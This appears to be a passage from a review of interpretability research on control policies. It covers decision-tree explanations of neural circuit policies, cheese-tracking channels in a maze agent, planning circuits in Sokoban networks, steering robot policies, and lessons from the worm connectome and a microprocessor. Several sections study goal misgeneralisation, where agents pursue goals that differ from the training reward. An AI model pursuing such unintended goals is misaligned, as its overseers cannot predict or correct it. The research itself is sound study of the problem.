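The trees have at most three levels of tests, and each branch has to cover at least 10% of the recorded moments. This keeps the trees short but leaves out rare cases. Each tree also uses data from only one moment at a time, although the recurrent networks have memory, so no branch can express that a cell's activation depends on how long the car has been turning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that people chose the named quantities in advance. For driving there were six: speed, heading, sideways and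 forward deviation, heading error relative to the lane, and road curvature. A cell that responds to a shadow or another car would look unresponsive, or would get a misleading rule based on whichever of the six changed at the same time.

In step 4, Wang and colleagues directly checked the interpretation of each cell. They took the branch that the classifier inferred from the cell's activation and measured what share of that branch's conditions were true at that moment. For the neural circuit policy, 59% were true on HalfCheetah and 47% on the pendulum. Most of the other networks had lower percentages. Someone who monitored these cells to find out what the robot was doing would often be wrong.

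### Three scores for separate roles

Locatello and colleagues could score image models against known factors, such as an object's shape. A policy has no known factors, so Wang and colleagues use the branches of all the cells' trees instead.

**Response variance** measures how much a cell's activation, rescaled to between 0 and 1, varies within one branch. If a cell takes the values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in one branch, the variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.007. The score is the average over branches and cells, and lower is better. Since the method fits each tree by reducing this same kind of variation, the score mostly measures how well a short tree fits the cell.

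**Mutual information gap** compares cells. For each strategy P, it takes the cell that carries the most information about P and asks how far ahead of the other cells it is:

gap = [ I(best cell; P) − I(next cell; P) ] / H(P)

Suppose P holds half the time, so H(P) is 1 bit. Nine times in ten, cell A is high when P holds and low when it doesn't. Cell B does the same three times in four. With the figures from the mountain car example, cell A carries 0.53 bits about P and cell B carries 0.19, so the gap is 0.34. A gap of 1 would mean that one cell identifies P perfectly and the others carry no information about it.

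The actual formula includes a correction, because strategies can overlap. A cell that follows "running forward fast" will also carry some information about "running forward slowly", and Wang and colleagues don't want to count that as sharing a role. They therefore find the other cell's own best strategy P′ and reduce its figure to

I(next cell; P) − I(P; P′), or zero if this is negative

If cell B's best strategy shares 0.10 bits with P, its figure drops from 0.19 to 0.09 and the gap rises to 0.44.

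This correction has a serious side effect when cells A and B follow P equally well and P is the best strategy for both. P′ is then P, and because a strategy shares all its information with itself, the correction subtracts a full bit.

| Cell B | Information about P | After correction | Gap without correction | Gap with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an unrelated strategy best | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
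| Follows an overlapping strategy best | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Does the same job as cell A | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

As printed, the formula gives its best score when two cells do the same job, which a gap measure should penalise. The code may differ from the formula.

**Modularity** looks at one cell at a time. It compares the information a cell carries about its best strategy P* with what it carries about the K − 1 others, using the same correction:

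modularity = 1 − Σ I(cell; P)² / [ (K − 1) × I(cell; P*)² ]

A cell with 0.5 bits of information about its best strategy, 0.25 about one other and none about the rest has a modularity of 1 − 0.0625 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.875 if there are three strategies in all, and 0.994 if there are 40. Ten cells with four to six branches each produce 40 to 60 strategies, so it isn't surprising that every network scored above 0.95 on HalfCheetah.

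### Six kinds of network compared

Wang and colleagues compared the neural circuit policy (NCP) with five other designs of similar size:

- a fully connected network without memory
- an LSTM
- a GRU, which is a simpler relative of the LSTM
- an ODE-RNN, whose cells follow a learned differential equation
- a CfC, which replaces the differential equation of the worm-like cells with a direct formula

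On the pendulum and HalfCheetah, each design learned from reward in five separate runs. The driving networks were trained with supervised learning on about 200,000 pairs of images and controls from a real-world dataset extended with simulated data. The driving results are therefore not about policies trained by reward.

| Network | HalfCheetah: gap | HalfCheetah: branches per cell | Driving: gap | Driving: branches per cell |
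|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.182 | 5.7 | 0.135 | 4.9 |
| GRU | 0.183 | 5.8 | 0.161 | 3.9 |
| LSTM | 0.145 | 5.6 | 0.195 | 4.3 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.188 | 6.0 | 0.159 | 5.3 |
| CfC | 0.160 | 5.9 | 0.139 | 5.5 |
| NCP | 0.216 | 3.9 | 0.390 | 4.1 |

On HalfCheetah, the NCP was ahead on all three scores and had the shortest trees. Its lead in branches is clear, but its lead in the gap is smaller than the standard deviation across its own training runs (0.042). Despite its simpler trees, it also had the highest average return, 5,823 against 5,187 for the fully connected network.

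On the pendulum, the NCP's gap was 0.365 and the fully connected network's was 0.301. When Wang and colleagues required each branch to cover at least 20% of the data, the NCP's gap fell to 0.343 and the fully connected network's rose to 0.380. The NCP's lead on driving is much larger, but the paper reports no variation between runs there. The GRU had fewer branches than the NCP, and both the GRU and the LSTM had higher modularity.

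All these gaps are far below 1. Even if the correction did no harm, a gap of 0.216 or 0.390 would mean that most strategies don't have a cell of their own.

The printed rules for one HalfCheetah network show the overlap. Four of its ten command cells first test the angle of the back foot, with thresholds of −0.06, −0.05, −0.04 and −0.02. Two of these cells have no other test in their trees, so they split the robot's movements in almost the same place and appear to do nearly the same job. The correction would remove most of the penalty for this duplication, which may have helped the NCP's score.

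The branch count can mislead too. In the driving NCP, one command cell has no rule because its activation doesn't follow any of the six quantities, but the method counts it as a single branch. Including this cell lowers the average to 4.1 branches per cell (33 branches across 8 cells), which makes the network look more readable.

The comparison also leaves out much of each network. On HalfCheetah, 17 observations pass through a layer of 256 cells before they reach the NCP. Within the NCP, Wang and colleagues interpret only the 10 command cells, not the 20 interneurons that feed into them. In the driving task, a convolutional network supplies 1,280 features. If each feature has four outgoing connections, as the listed settings imply, 5,120 connections lead into the circuit's 20 interneurons.

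Small size does not seem to produce good scores either. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to 128 activations from a Decision Transformer, a much larger policy with a return of about 10,000 on HalfCheetah. Its gap was 0.167, within the range of the five small rivals, and its response variance of 0.007 was lower than any small network's.

### A gait cell and a tripping cell

Wang and colleagues examined two command cells of the HalfCheetah NCP in more detail. Cell 7's activity rises and falls with the robot's stride. Its tree first tests the angle of the back thigh and then, on one branch, how fast the front shin is moving. The researchers say that these tests roughly separate the phase when the feet are on the ground from when they are in the air.

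The description fits the plots, but it doesn't show that cell 7 has a separate role. Almost every joint of a running robot moves in step with the stride, so a cell that responds to any of these joints will also follow the stride. The trees for cells 2 and 7 also both split on the back thigh's angle, at −0.29 and −0.27 respectively.

Wang and colleagues connect two branches of cell 3 with failures, one in which the robot's foot touches down too early and another in which the body tips forward into a flip. They suggest monitoring such cells to detect trouble. As support, they report the average reward for forward movement in the steps after each branch becomes active.

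| Branch | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early touchdown | 5.41 | 5.41 | 6.05 | 6.73 |
| All other moments | 6.24 | 6.23 | 6.03 | 5.81 |
| Forward flip | 7.15 | 6.43 | 5.39 | 5.00 |
| All other moments | 5.36 | 5.79 | 6.43 | 6.66 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the drop after an early touchdown as the foot braking the robot, and the rise and fall after a forward flip as the body lunging ahead and landing badly.

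The same figures reveal how often each branch is active. The average reward over the whole recording has to be almost the same whether one measures it one step later or four steps later. If the early touchdown branch is active for a share p of the time, then

5.405p + 6.235(1 − p) = 6.730p + 5.813(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.24. The same calculation for the forward flip gives 0.38. Both results imply an overall average of 6.03 per step, and the columns for two and three steps agree.

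The two "failure" branches would therefore cover about 62% of all moments, but a robot that runs well can't be tripping that often. The branches are more likely ordinary phases of the stride, in which the body speeds up and slows down. This would also explain why the robot is faster than usual four steps after an "early touchdown". Cell 3 therefore looks like another gait cell. Real trips may well fall into the same branches, since they involve similar joint angles, but an alarm based on cell 3 would also go off during normal running.

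### Removing cells from the driving network

The best evidence that these readings have some value comes from an intervention. Wang and colleagues read the trees of the driving NCP's eight command cells and looked for cells the car might not need. The candidates were cells 3 and 4, which mostly followed speed, a quantity that matters little for staying in the lane, and cell 7, the only one without a rule. They then removed each command cell in turn and measured how much of the path the car covered without crashing.

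| Removed cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of path covered | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The intact network covered the whole path. The trees had suggested that three cells were unnecessary, and removing any one of them made almost no difference. Removing any other cell ruined the driving.

This success goes further than anything published for the worm circuit, but it supports a claim about which cells matter, not about what each one does. The five important cells have necessity scores between 0.71 and 0.97 on Barez and colleagues' measure. These scores give no evidence of specificity, because each of these removals made the car leave the road early.

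A more precise test of whether the cells have different jobs would be to remove each one in turn and record where the car fails. Cell 1's tree has only one rule, which depends on whether the heading error is above 0.05. If that rule describes its role, a car without cell 1 should go wrong mainly when it points too far to that side, and a car without cell 0, whose tree tests the heading first, should go wrong elsewhere.

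### Can people use the rules?

For most of the comparison, Wang and colleagues measured readability by counting the branches per cell, the conditions per branch and the new symbols, rather than asking people. They based these counts on an earlier user study by Lage and colleagues, which found that people take longer over explanations that are longer or introduce more new concepts, and like them less.

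The mutual information gap agreed best with these counts. On driving, the rank correlations were between 0.66 and 0.77, which is weak evidence because it comes from only six networks. Part of the agreement also arises because the same trees supply both the strategies for the gap and the explanations whose length the researchers count. An independent check would need strategies from another source, such as people who label videos of the robot.

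They also ran a study with ten people. In each question, participants saw a camera image with the rules read from the network's cells, and picked which of two steering angles they thought the network would output. One angle was the network's own, and the other was a random angle in the opposite direction. Participants were right 64.8% of the time with the NCP's rules and 60.3% with the other networks' rules. This difference of 4.5 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation for the NCP's rules, which was 6.5 points.

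Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules help people, because both figures are above the 50% expected from guessing. But the participants could also see the road, and anyone who sees a bend to the left can guess that the car will steer left. No question showed the image alone, so we can't tell how much the participants learned from the cells and how much they already knew about driving.

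## What has been found inside larger policies?

The worm circuit and the 19-cell driving network are small enough to plot every cell. In a policy with millions of weights, researchers usually look for one piece of information at a time, such as the position of a goal or the route to it, and then change the activations that seem to encode it.

Many of these networks are convolutional, meaning they pass small filters called kernels over an image to produce grids of activations called channels. All the cells in a channel do the same calculation at different positions, so one description can cover hundreds of cells.

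### A maze network that tracks the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that searches mazes for cheese. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner earned nearly the same reward.

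Mini and colleagues ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was not in the corner. Each maze had a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. A statistical model predicted the outcome from three distances and was correct 82.4% of the time, so the agent doesn't choose at random. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, or close to the decision square in either steps or a straight line.

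An agent that only counted steps would ignore the straight-line distance, so Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese triggers pursuit when it looks close. The evidence is weak. Without the straight-line distance to the decision square, the model's accuracy fell only to 81.7%. Among 13 networks trained with corners of different sizes, this distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

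To find out where the network stores the cheese's position, the researchers inspected a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels of 16 × 16 cells. In 11 of the channels, activations were high at the cheese's position. If these channels carry only that position, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change the agent's behavior as long as the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, the agent should behave as if the cheese were there.

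Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, swapping the cheese channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese at random positions and by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60% respectively. The cheese channels had a larger effect than random ones even with the cheese in the same place, and Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent.

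### Redirecting the agent

The researchers also edited the channels by hand, setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation's position.

To measure how well this works, they calculated a score for the shortest path from the start to each square:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

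Here p₁ to p_t are the probabilities of the t actions along the path. On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are per action, so an agent with a score of 0.647 follows a ten-step path without deviating only 0.647¹⁰ of the time, or about 1.3%, although it may still arrive after a pause or detour.

The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on a square drew the agent there more reliably than any edit did, which suggests that the network also represents the cheese's location outside these 11 channels.

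Another intervention used a direction across all 32,768 activations instead of a few channels. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer with and without the cheese in the maze and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so, although it should have if the vector set how strongly the agent pursues cheese. In most of the mazes they show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results suggest that the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular location, not the strength of a goal.

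### A goal that the designers did not intend

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal outside its training conditions. Nobody could have detected it by watching this agent in training, because the cheese was always near the corner. The agent's behaviour also depends heavily on the training mazes. Networks trained with the cheese only in the 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 squares at the top-right corner never pursued cheese outside the top-right region.

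The interventions show that the network tracks the cheese and uses its position, so the agent has not simply learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. But it still heads for the corner in some mazes. Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on the context.

The 11 channels carry the position of an object, so "goal" is a generous word for them. The researchers did not identify similar channels for the corner or a mechanism that weighs it against the cheese. Predictions based on their three distances are still wrong about the agent's choice in more than one maze in six. The channels are useful for explaining what can attract the agent, but less useful for explaining which attraction it will follow.

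### How does a plan differ from a reflex?

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and a careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), examines a network that learned to play this game well from rewards alone, without being given a model of how moves change the board.

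The network uses the DRC design from Guez and colleagues. It has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels, and runs through all three layers three times before every move. Each run is called a tick.

A reflex maps the current observation to the next action. A plan also includes later actions, and Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans only if it

- forms sequences of possible future actions,
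- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- lets them influence what it does.

Good play doesn't prove any of this, because a large collection of reflexes might solve the same puzzles. A probe that predicts later moves doesn't prove it either, because the later moves of an agent with fixed reflexes are also predictable from the board, and a flexible probe could compute them itself.

Bush and colleagues used very small probes. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. A probe had 160 weights and received only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what they predicted.

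The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they changed before the agent moved. In some levels, the network first extended a route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the predictions steadily improved. A policy without memory would not benefit from waiting, because the board stays the same.

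### Changing the route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a set of weights w for each answer, and adding w to the activations g at a square makes the network represent that answer more strongly:

g_new = g + w

They built levels with a short and a long route, marked the short route as "never", and added one arrow at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The agent had to walk the long route in half the levels and push a box along it in the other half. The controls used random weights of a similar size.

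| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest. In their examples, the decoded plan switched to the long route after the edit. Simply avoiding the marked squares could also have led the agent onto the long route, since these levels offered only two routes, but it wouldn't explain the change in the plan.

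Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. To edit the plan, they raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a target α with the smallest possible change in the activations h:

h_new = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

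where p holds the probe's weights. With h = (1, 2) and p = (3, 4), for example, the score h·p is 11. Raising it to 30 requires adding 19/25 of p, which gives (3.28, 5.04).

These edits changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent tended to resist pushes that would jam a box, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movements, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. The probe could predict these movements fairly well, but the network apparently relied much less on what the probe had found than it did for boxes.

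### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward by 0.1. They suspected that the circling gives the network time to improve its plan.

Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can be fatal, which is consistent with this explanation. The probe's accuracy score was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at similar moments elsewhere. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside circles. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced circles with waiting, the agent took the same path for the next 30 steps or more in at least 60% of the levels.

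The way the plan grows over several steps shows why the agent is walking in a circle, which no single snapshot of the cells would show.

### How channels and kernels extend a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could often identify a DRC network's plan without a probe. A probe combines many channels, including some that merely correlate with the plan. They instead inspected all 96 channels individually and found that many represent a direction of movement. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent is likely to push a box right from there later. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square.

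The researchers called 59 of the channels path channels because they carry the routes of boxes and the agent. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's next action.

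| Edited activations | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next action over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The cells for the next action score highest, but they are the weakest evidence of planning, because a purely reactive network would also have them and editing them would work just as well. The box-movement channels are stronger evidence because they also represent pushes that are still many steps away.

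The plan is spread over the board in these channels, so the kernels that connect them show how the network builds it. Suppose a corridor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6.

1. Kernels that respond to the board activate "box right" at square 1, where the box is, and at square 6, next to the target.
2. Forward kernels extend the route from the box to square 2, and backward kernels extend it from the target to square 5.
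3. Another round adds squares 3 and 4, and the two halves meet.

Working from the box alone would take five rounds instead of two. Negative signals from the target and walls stop the kernels from extending the route past the target. Other, weaker kernels extend a route around a corner, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

The same kernels let the network abandon a bad route. When a route runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the kernels spread the negative value back along the route until another route takes over. In one level, the researchers changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

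If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route stays active. Removing the kernels between two such channels left both routes active. The 2024 paper had reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing several plans. The later experiments show several routes competing, though the network doesn't seem to compare their expected rewards.

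### Does the network prefer short routes?

Each step reduces the reward, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network prefers shorter routes. They planted two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

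The network therefore seems to favour whichever route connects strongly first. In normal play this is usually the shortest, because short routes take fewer rounds to build. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and that its goal differs slightly from the training reward. The difference has little effect in ordinary levels, and exposing it took an artificial starting state. As in the maze, the network had learned a rule that matched the reward during training but was not identical to it.

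### What the Sokoban account leaves unexplained

This account is much fuller than any of the maze network, and it led to a successful repair. The original network fails on large boards because its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, where it had failed above 15 × 15. A larger factor could make the plan loop or become chaotic.

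Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and a label doesn't capture everything a channel does. They tried to predict each channel from the current board and the moves that followed. The correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, so the board and moves account for roughly 44% of the variation in those channels. It was 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.40 for the unlabelled ones. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their simple model left out rejected routes and gradual changes.

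The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, and the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

An automatic labelling method found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different starting points. This is better evidence than the published interpretations of single worm circuits. However, all five networks share a design that suits the task unusually well, because every channel has a separate position for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another kind of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

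### Concepts and look-ahead in chess

Chess networks have been explained less completely. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, represents concepts specific to the game. Such work usually explains a network in terms of directions across many cells, which researchers identify with linear probes. These probes do not show how the network chooses a move.

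In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela Chess Zero, another strong chess network, looks a few moves ahead. Bush and colleagues point out that this work did not examine a wider ability to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues add that studies of this kind explain particular mechanisms without describing the whole algorithm.

### Words inside robot policies

Vision-language-action models are robot policies built from networks already trained on large amounts of text and images. They usually learn to control robots by imitating recorded movements instead of by maximizing rewards. They receive camera images and an instruction, such as "put the toy on the plate", and output movements as tokens, the units in which language models read and write text.

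Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for cells tied to ideas such as "fast" or "up". They studied the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_m w_m

Here f_i is the activation of cell i, which depends on the input, and w_i is the cell's fixed set of output weights. Because w_i has the same form as the network's final output, the researchers could calculate which tokens the cell makes more likely. A cell that raises the probability of words such as "quick" and "rapid" may represent the concept "fast".

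One study sampled ten cells from each layer of the model π0 and counted a cell as interpretable if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens had something in common. Such cells were about as common in π0 as in the language model it was built from. The standard is lenient, since a person can often find a link among 4 of 30 words. The result shows that meanings from the language model survive in π0, but not that they affect movement.

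Häon and colleagues tested how groups of cells with a shared theme affect movement by fixing the cells' activations at a value α. If a cell's activation is 0.5, fixing it at 10 adds 9.5 times the cell's output weights to the layer's output. They tried groups of 10 and 20 cells in OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ten simulated tasks such as placing objects in containers.

The robot's gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" cells than with the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large across settings, so steering did not always have the labelled effect. Moving further also doesn't mean the robot completed the task. When the researchers changed only the early layers, the cells for "up" had almost no effect, with an average displacement of 0.007, compared with 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers.

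The explanation here resembles cell-level transparency, but it covers only a small group of single cells, which were chosen because their output weights looked meaningful. It explains little about the other cells that produce a movement, or about what activates the chosen ones.

### What carried over to a real robot

Häon and colleagues then used a 3-billion-parameter version of π0 to control a real UR5 robot arm. They tried to steer how high the arm lifted a toy penguin when putting it in a basket, and how fast it moved a toy seal when putting it on a plate. For comparison, they ran the policy without steering, added words such as "low" to the instruction, and activated random cells.

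They report that steering also worked on the physical arm without any training for the steering itself. But the policy needed further training to do these tasks on their robot, so they first trained it on 75 demonstrations with the penguin and 120 with the seal. They deliberately varied the height and speed of the demonstrations, without mentioning this in the instructions.

The robot had therefore already practised high and low lifts, and fast and slow movements. Cells associated with these words kept their link to these differences in movement, which nobody had labelled, so an operator could use the cells to choose how the robot moves without collecting labels. The result doesn't show that the same cells could produce a kind of movement missing from the robot's training.

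### Sparse features and missing links to action

Because many cells are polysemantic, other researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction across many cells. Häon and colleagues avoided the method because it needs a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) cites work by Khan and colleagues that used sparse autoencoders to find directions for steering Magma, another model of this kind.

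Features that reproduce the activations well can still lack information needed for movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a study by Grant and colleagues of five models, in which averaging the activations over all tokens destroyed information needed for the action, even though the reconstruction looked good. For example, if a cell's activation is 2 at one token and −2 at another, the average is 0, and a feature set can reproduce that average perfectly without recording that the two activations differed.

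Comparing models is also difficult, because an autoencoder trained on one model produces its own features, which may not match those from another. Finding a "fast" feature in one policy therefore doesn't identify a "fast" feature in another.

Even clear internal information may not reach the robot's movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, probes could read the link between language and scene with more than 99% accuracy, and the paper places the fault in the later part of the network that produces actions. The Sokoban researchers could follow a plan all the way to the next move, but in robot policies the step from internal information to action is still largely unexplained. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* studies this step in two recent models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and notes that no earlier work had systematically examined where their action-producing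 parts process changes in an instruction.

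## Does knowing every cell and connection amount to understanding?

A person could inspect every cell of a controller with a dozen cells, but not every cell of a robot policy with billions of weights. The argument for cell-level transparency starts from this difference. A policy's actions depend only on its inputs, cells and connections. Someone who knows what each cell computes and how it influences every other cell therefore knows every cause inside the policy, so nothing about the policy is hidden from them.

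The argument assumes that the list of parts and influences is complete, and that someone with that list can work out what the system is doing. The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of the first assumption, because biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades, and an old microprocessor is a good test of the second.

### What the worm's wiring left out

J. G. White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986. Many researchers have since used it to design experiments, but *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020) quotes the view that the wiring diagram "by itself has not explained anything".

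A wiring diagram shows which nerve cells touch, but often not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose nerve cells fire when light hits them and glow when active. In 113 worms, they activated one cell every 30 seconds and recorded the responses of the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of cells, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one cell reliably changed the activity of the other, either directly or through cells in between.

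Some results matched the wiring. Pairs of cells with a direct connection were more likely to show a response than pairs without one, and activating the cell AVE excited AVA, which receives many synapses from it. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

To find out what the wiring predicts when signals can take every path, Randi and colleagues simulated the network. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring data and its sign from the genes each cell uses. They scored the predictions with

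R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, but theirs scored below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When they adjusted the connections' strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding new connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

Part of the reason is that worm cells also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. The left and right AVD cells have at most a very weak wired connection, but activating the right one excited the left. This response disappeared in mutants that lack a protein needed to release many of these chemicals. The researchers found 53 pairs of cells that seem to communicate only this way. The retrained parking circuit includes the AVD class but models only wired connections.

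The worms in these experiments could not move around, and their genetic changes made them much less active than normal worms. The simulation also depends on assumptions about how fast cells respond, which may account for some of its errors. Still, the measured responses predicted which cells are active together in undisturbed worms better than the wiring did.

Later simulations still leave out parts of the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core set of the cells that control forward and backward movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* builds a larger model from the wiring but leaves out the drifting chemicals. It groups the cells differently from an analysis of Randi and colleagues' measurements, though the model and the analysis don't cover exactly the same cells.

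The worm therefore shows that a map of connections can omit important influences. An artificial policy doesn't have this problem, because its weights set the strength and sign of every connection and its cells affect each other only through those connections.

### A microprocessor with every transistor known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation runs the original games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Because engineers know exactly how the chip works, Jonas and Kording could check whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal it.

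The lesion experiment tested whether the chip could start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* with one transistor at a time forced to stay on. A game counted as lost if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

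(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them is probably slightly off.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the 186 transistors in the third row include "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that have nothing to do with any particular game. If only *Donkey Kong* uses a certain operation before its first frame, breaking that operation stops only *Donkey Kong*, but any other game that used it would fail too.

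This is a serious problem for the tests that researchers apply to policies. If disabling a transistor stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other two games running, the transistor is perfectly necessary for Donkey Kong and perfectly specific to it among the three games. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" would pass both tests and still be wrong about what the transistor does.

Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

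For comparison, Jonas and Kording describe what an engineering student learns. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes the numbers in its registers (small internal stores) or exchanges data with the outside. An arithmetic unit does the sums. This account hardly mentions individual transistors, but it applies to any program, including games nobody has tested.

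### Lesions in combination

Jonas and Kording note that a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains. Brown's 2014 essay *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already described an imaginary scientist who studies computers damaged by hammer blows and learns which parts are necessary, but not how a computer works. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) accepts the microprocessor result and recommends testing research methods on fully known systems.

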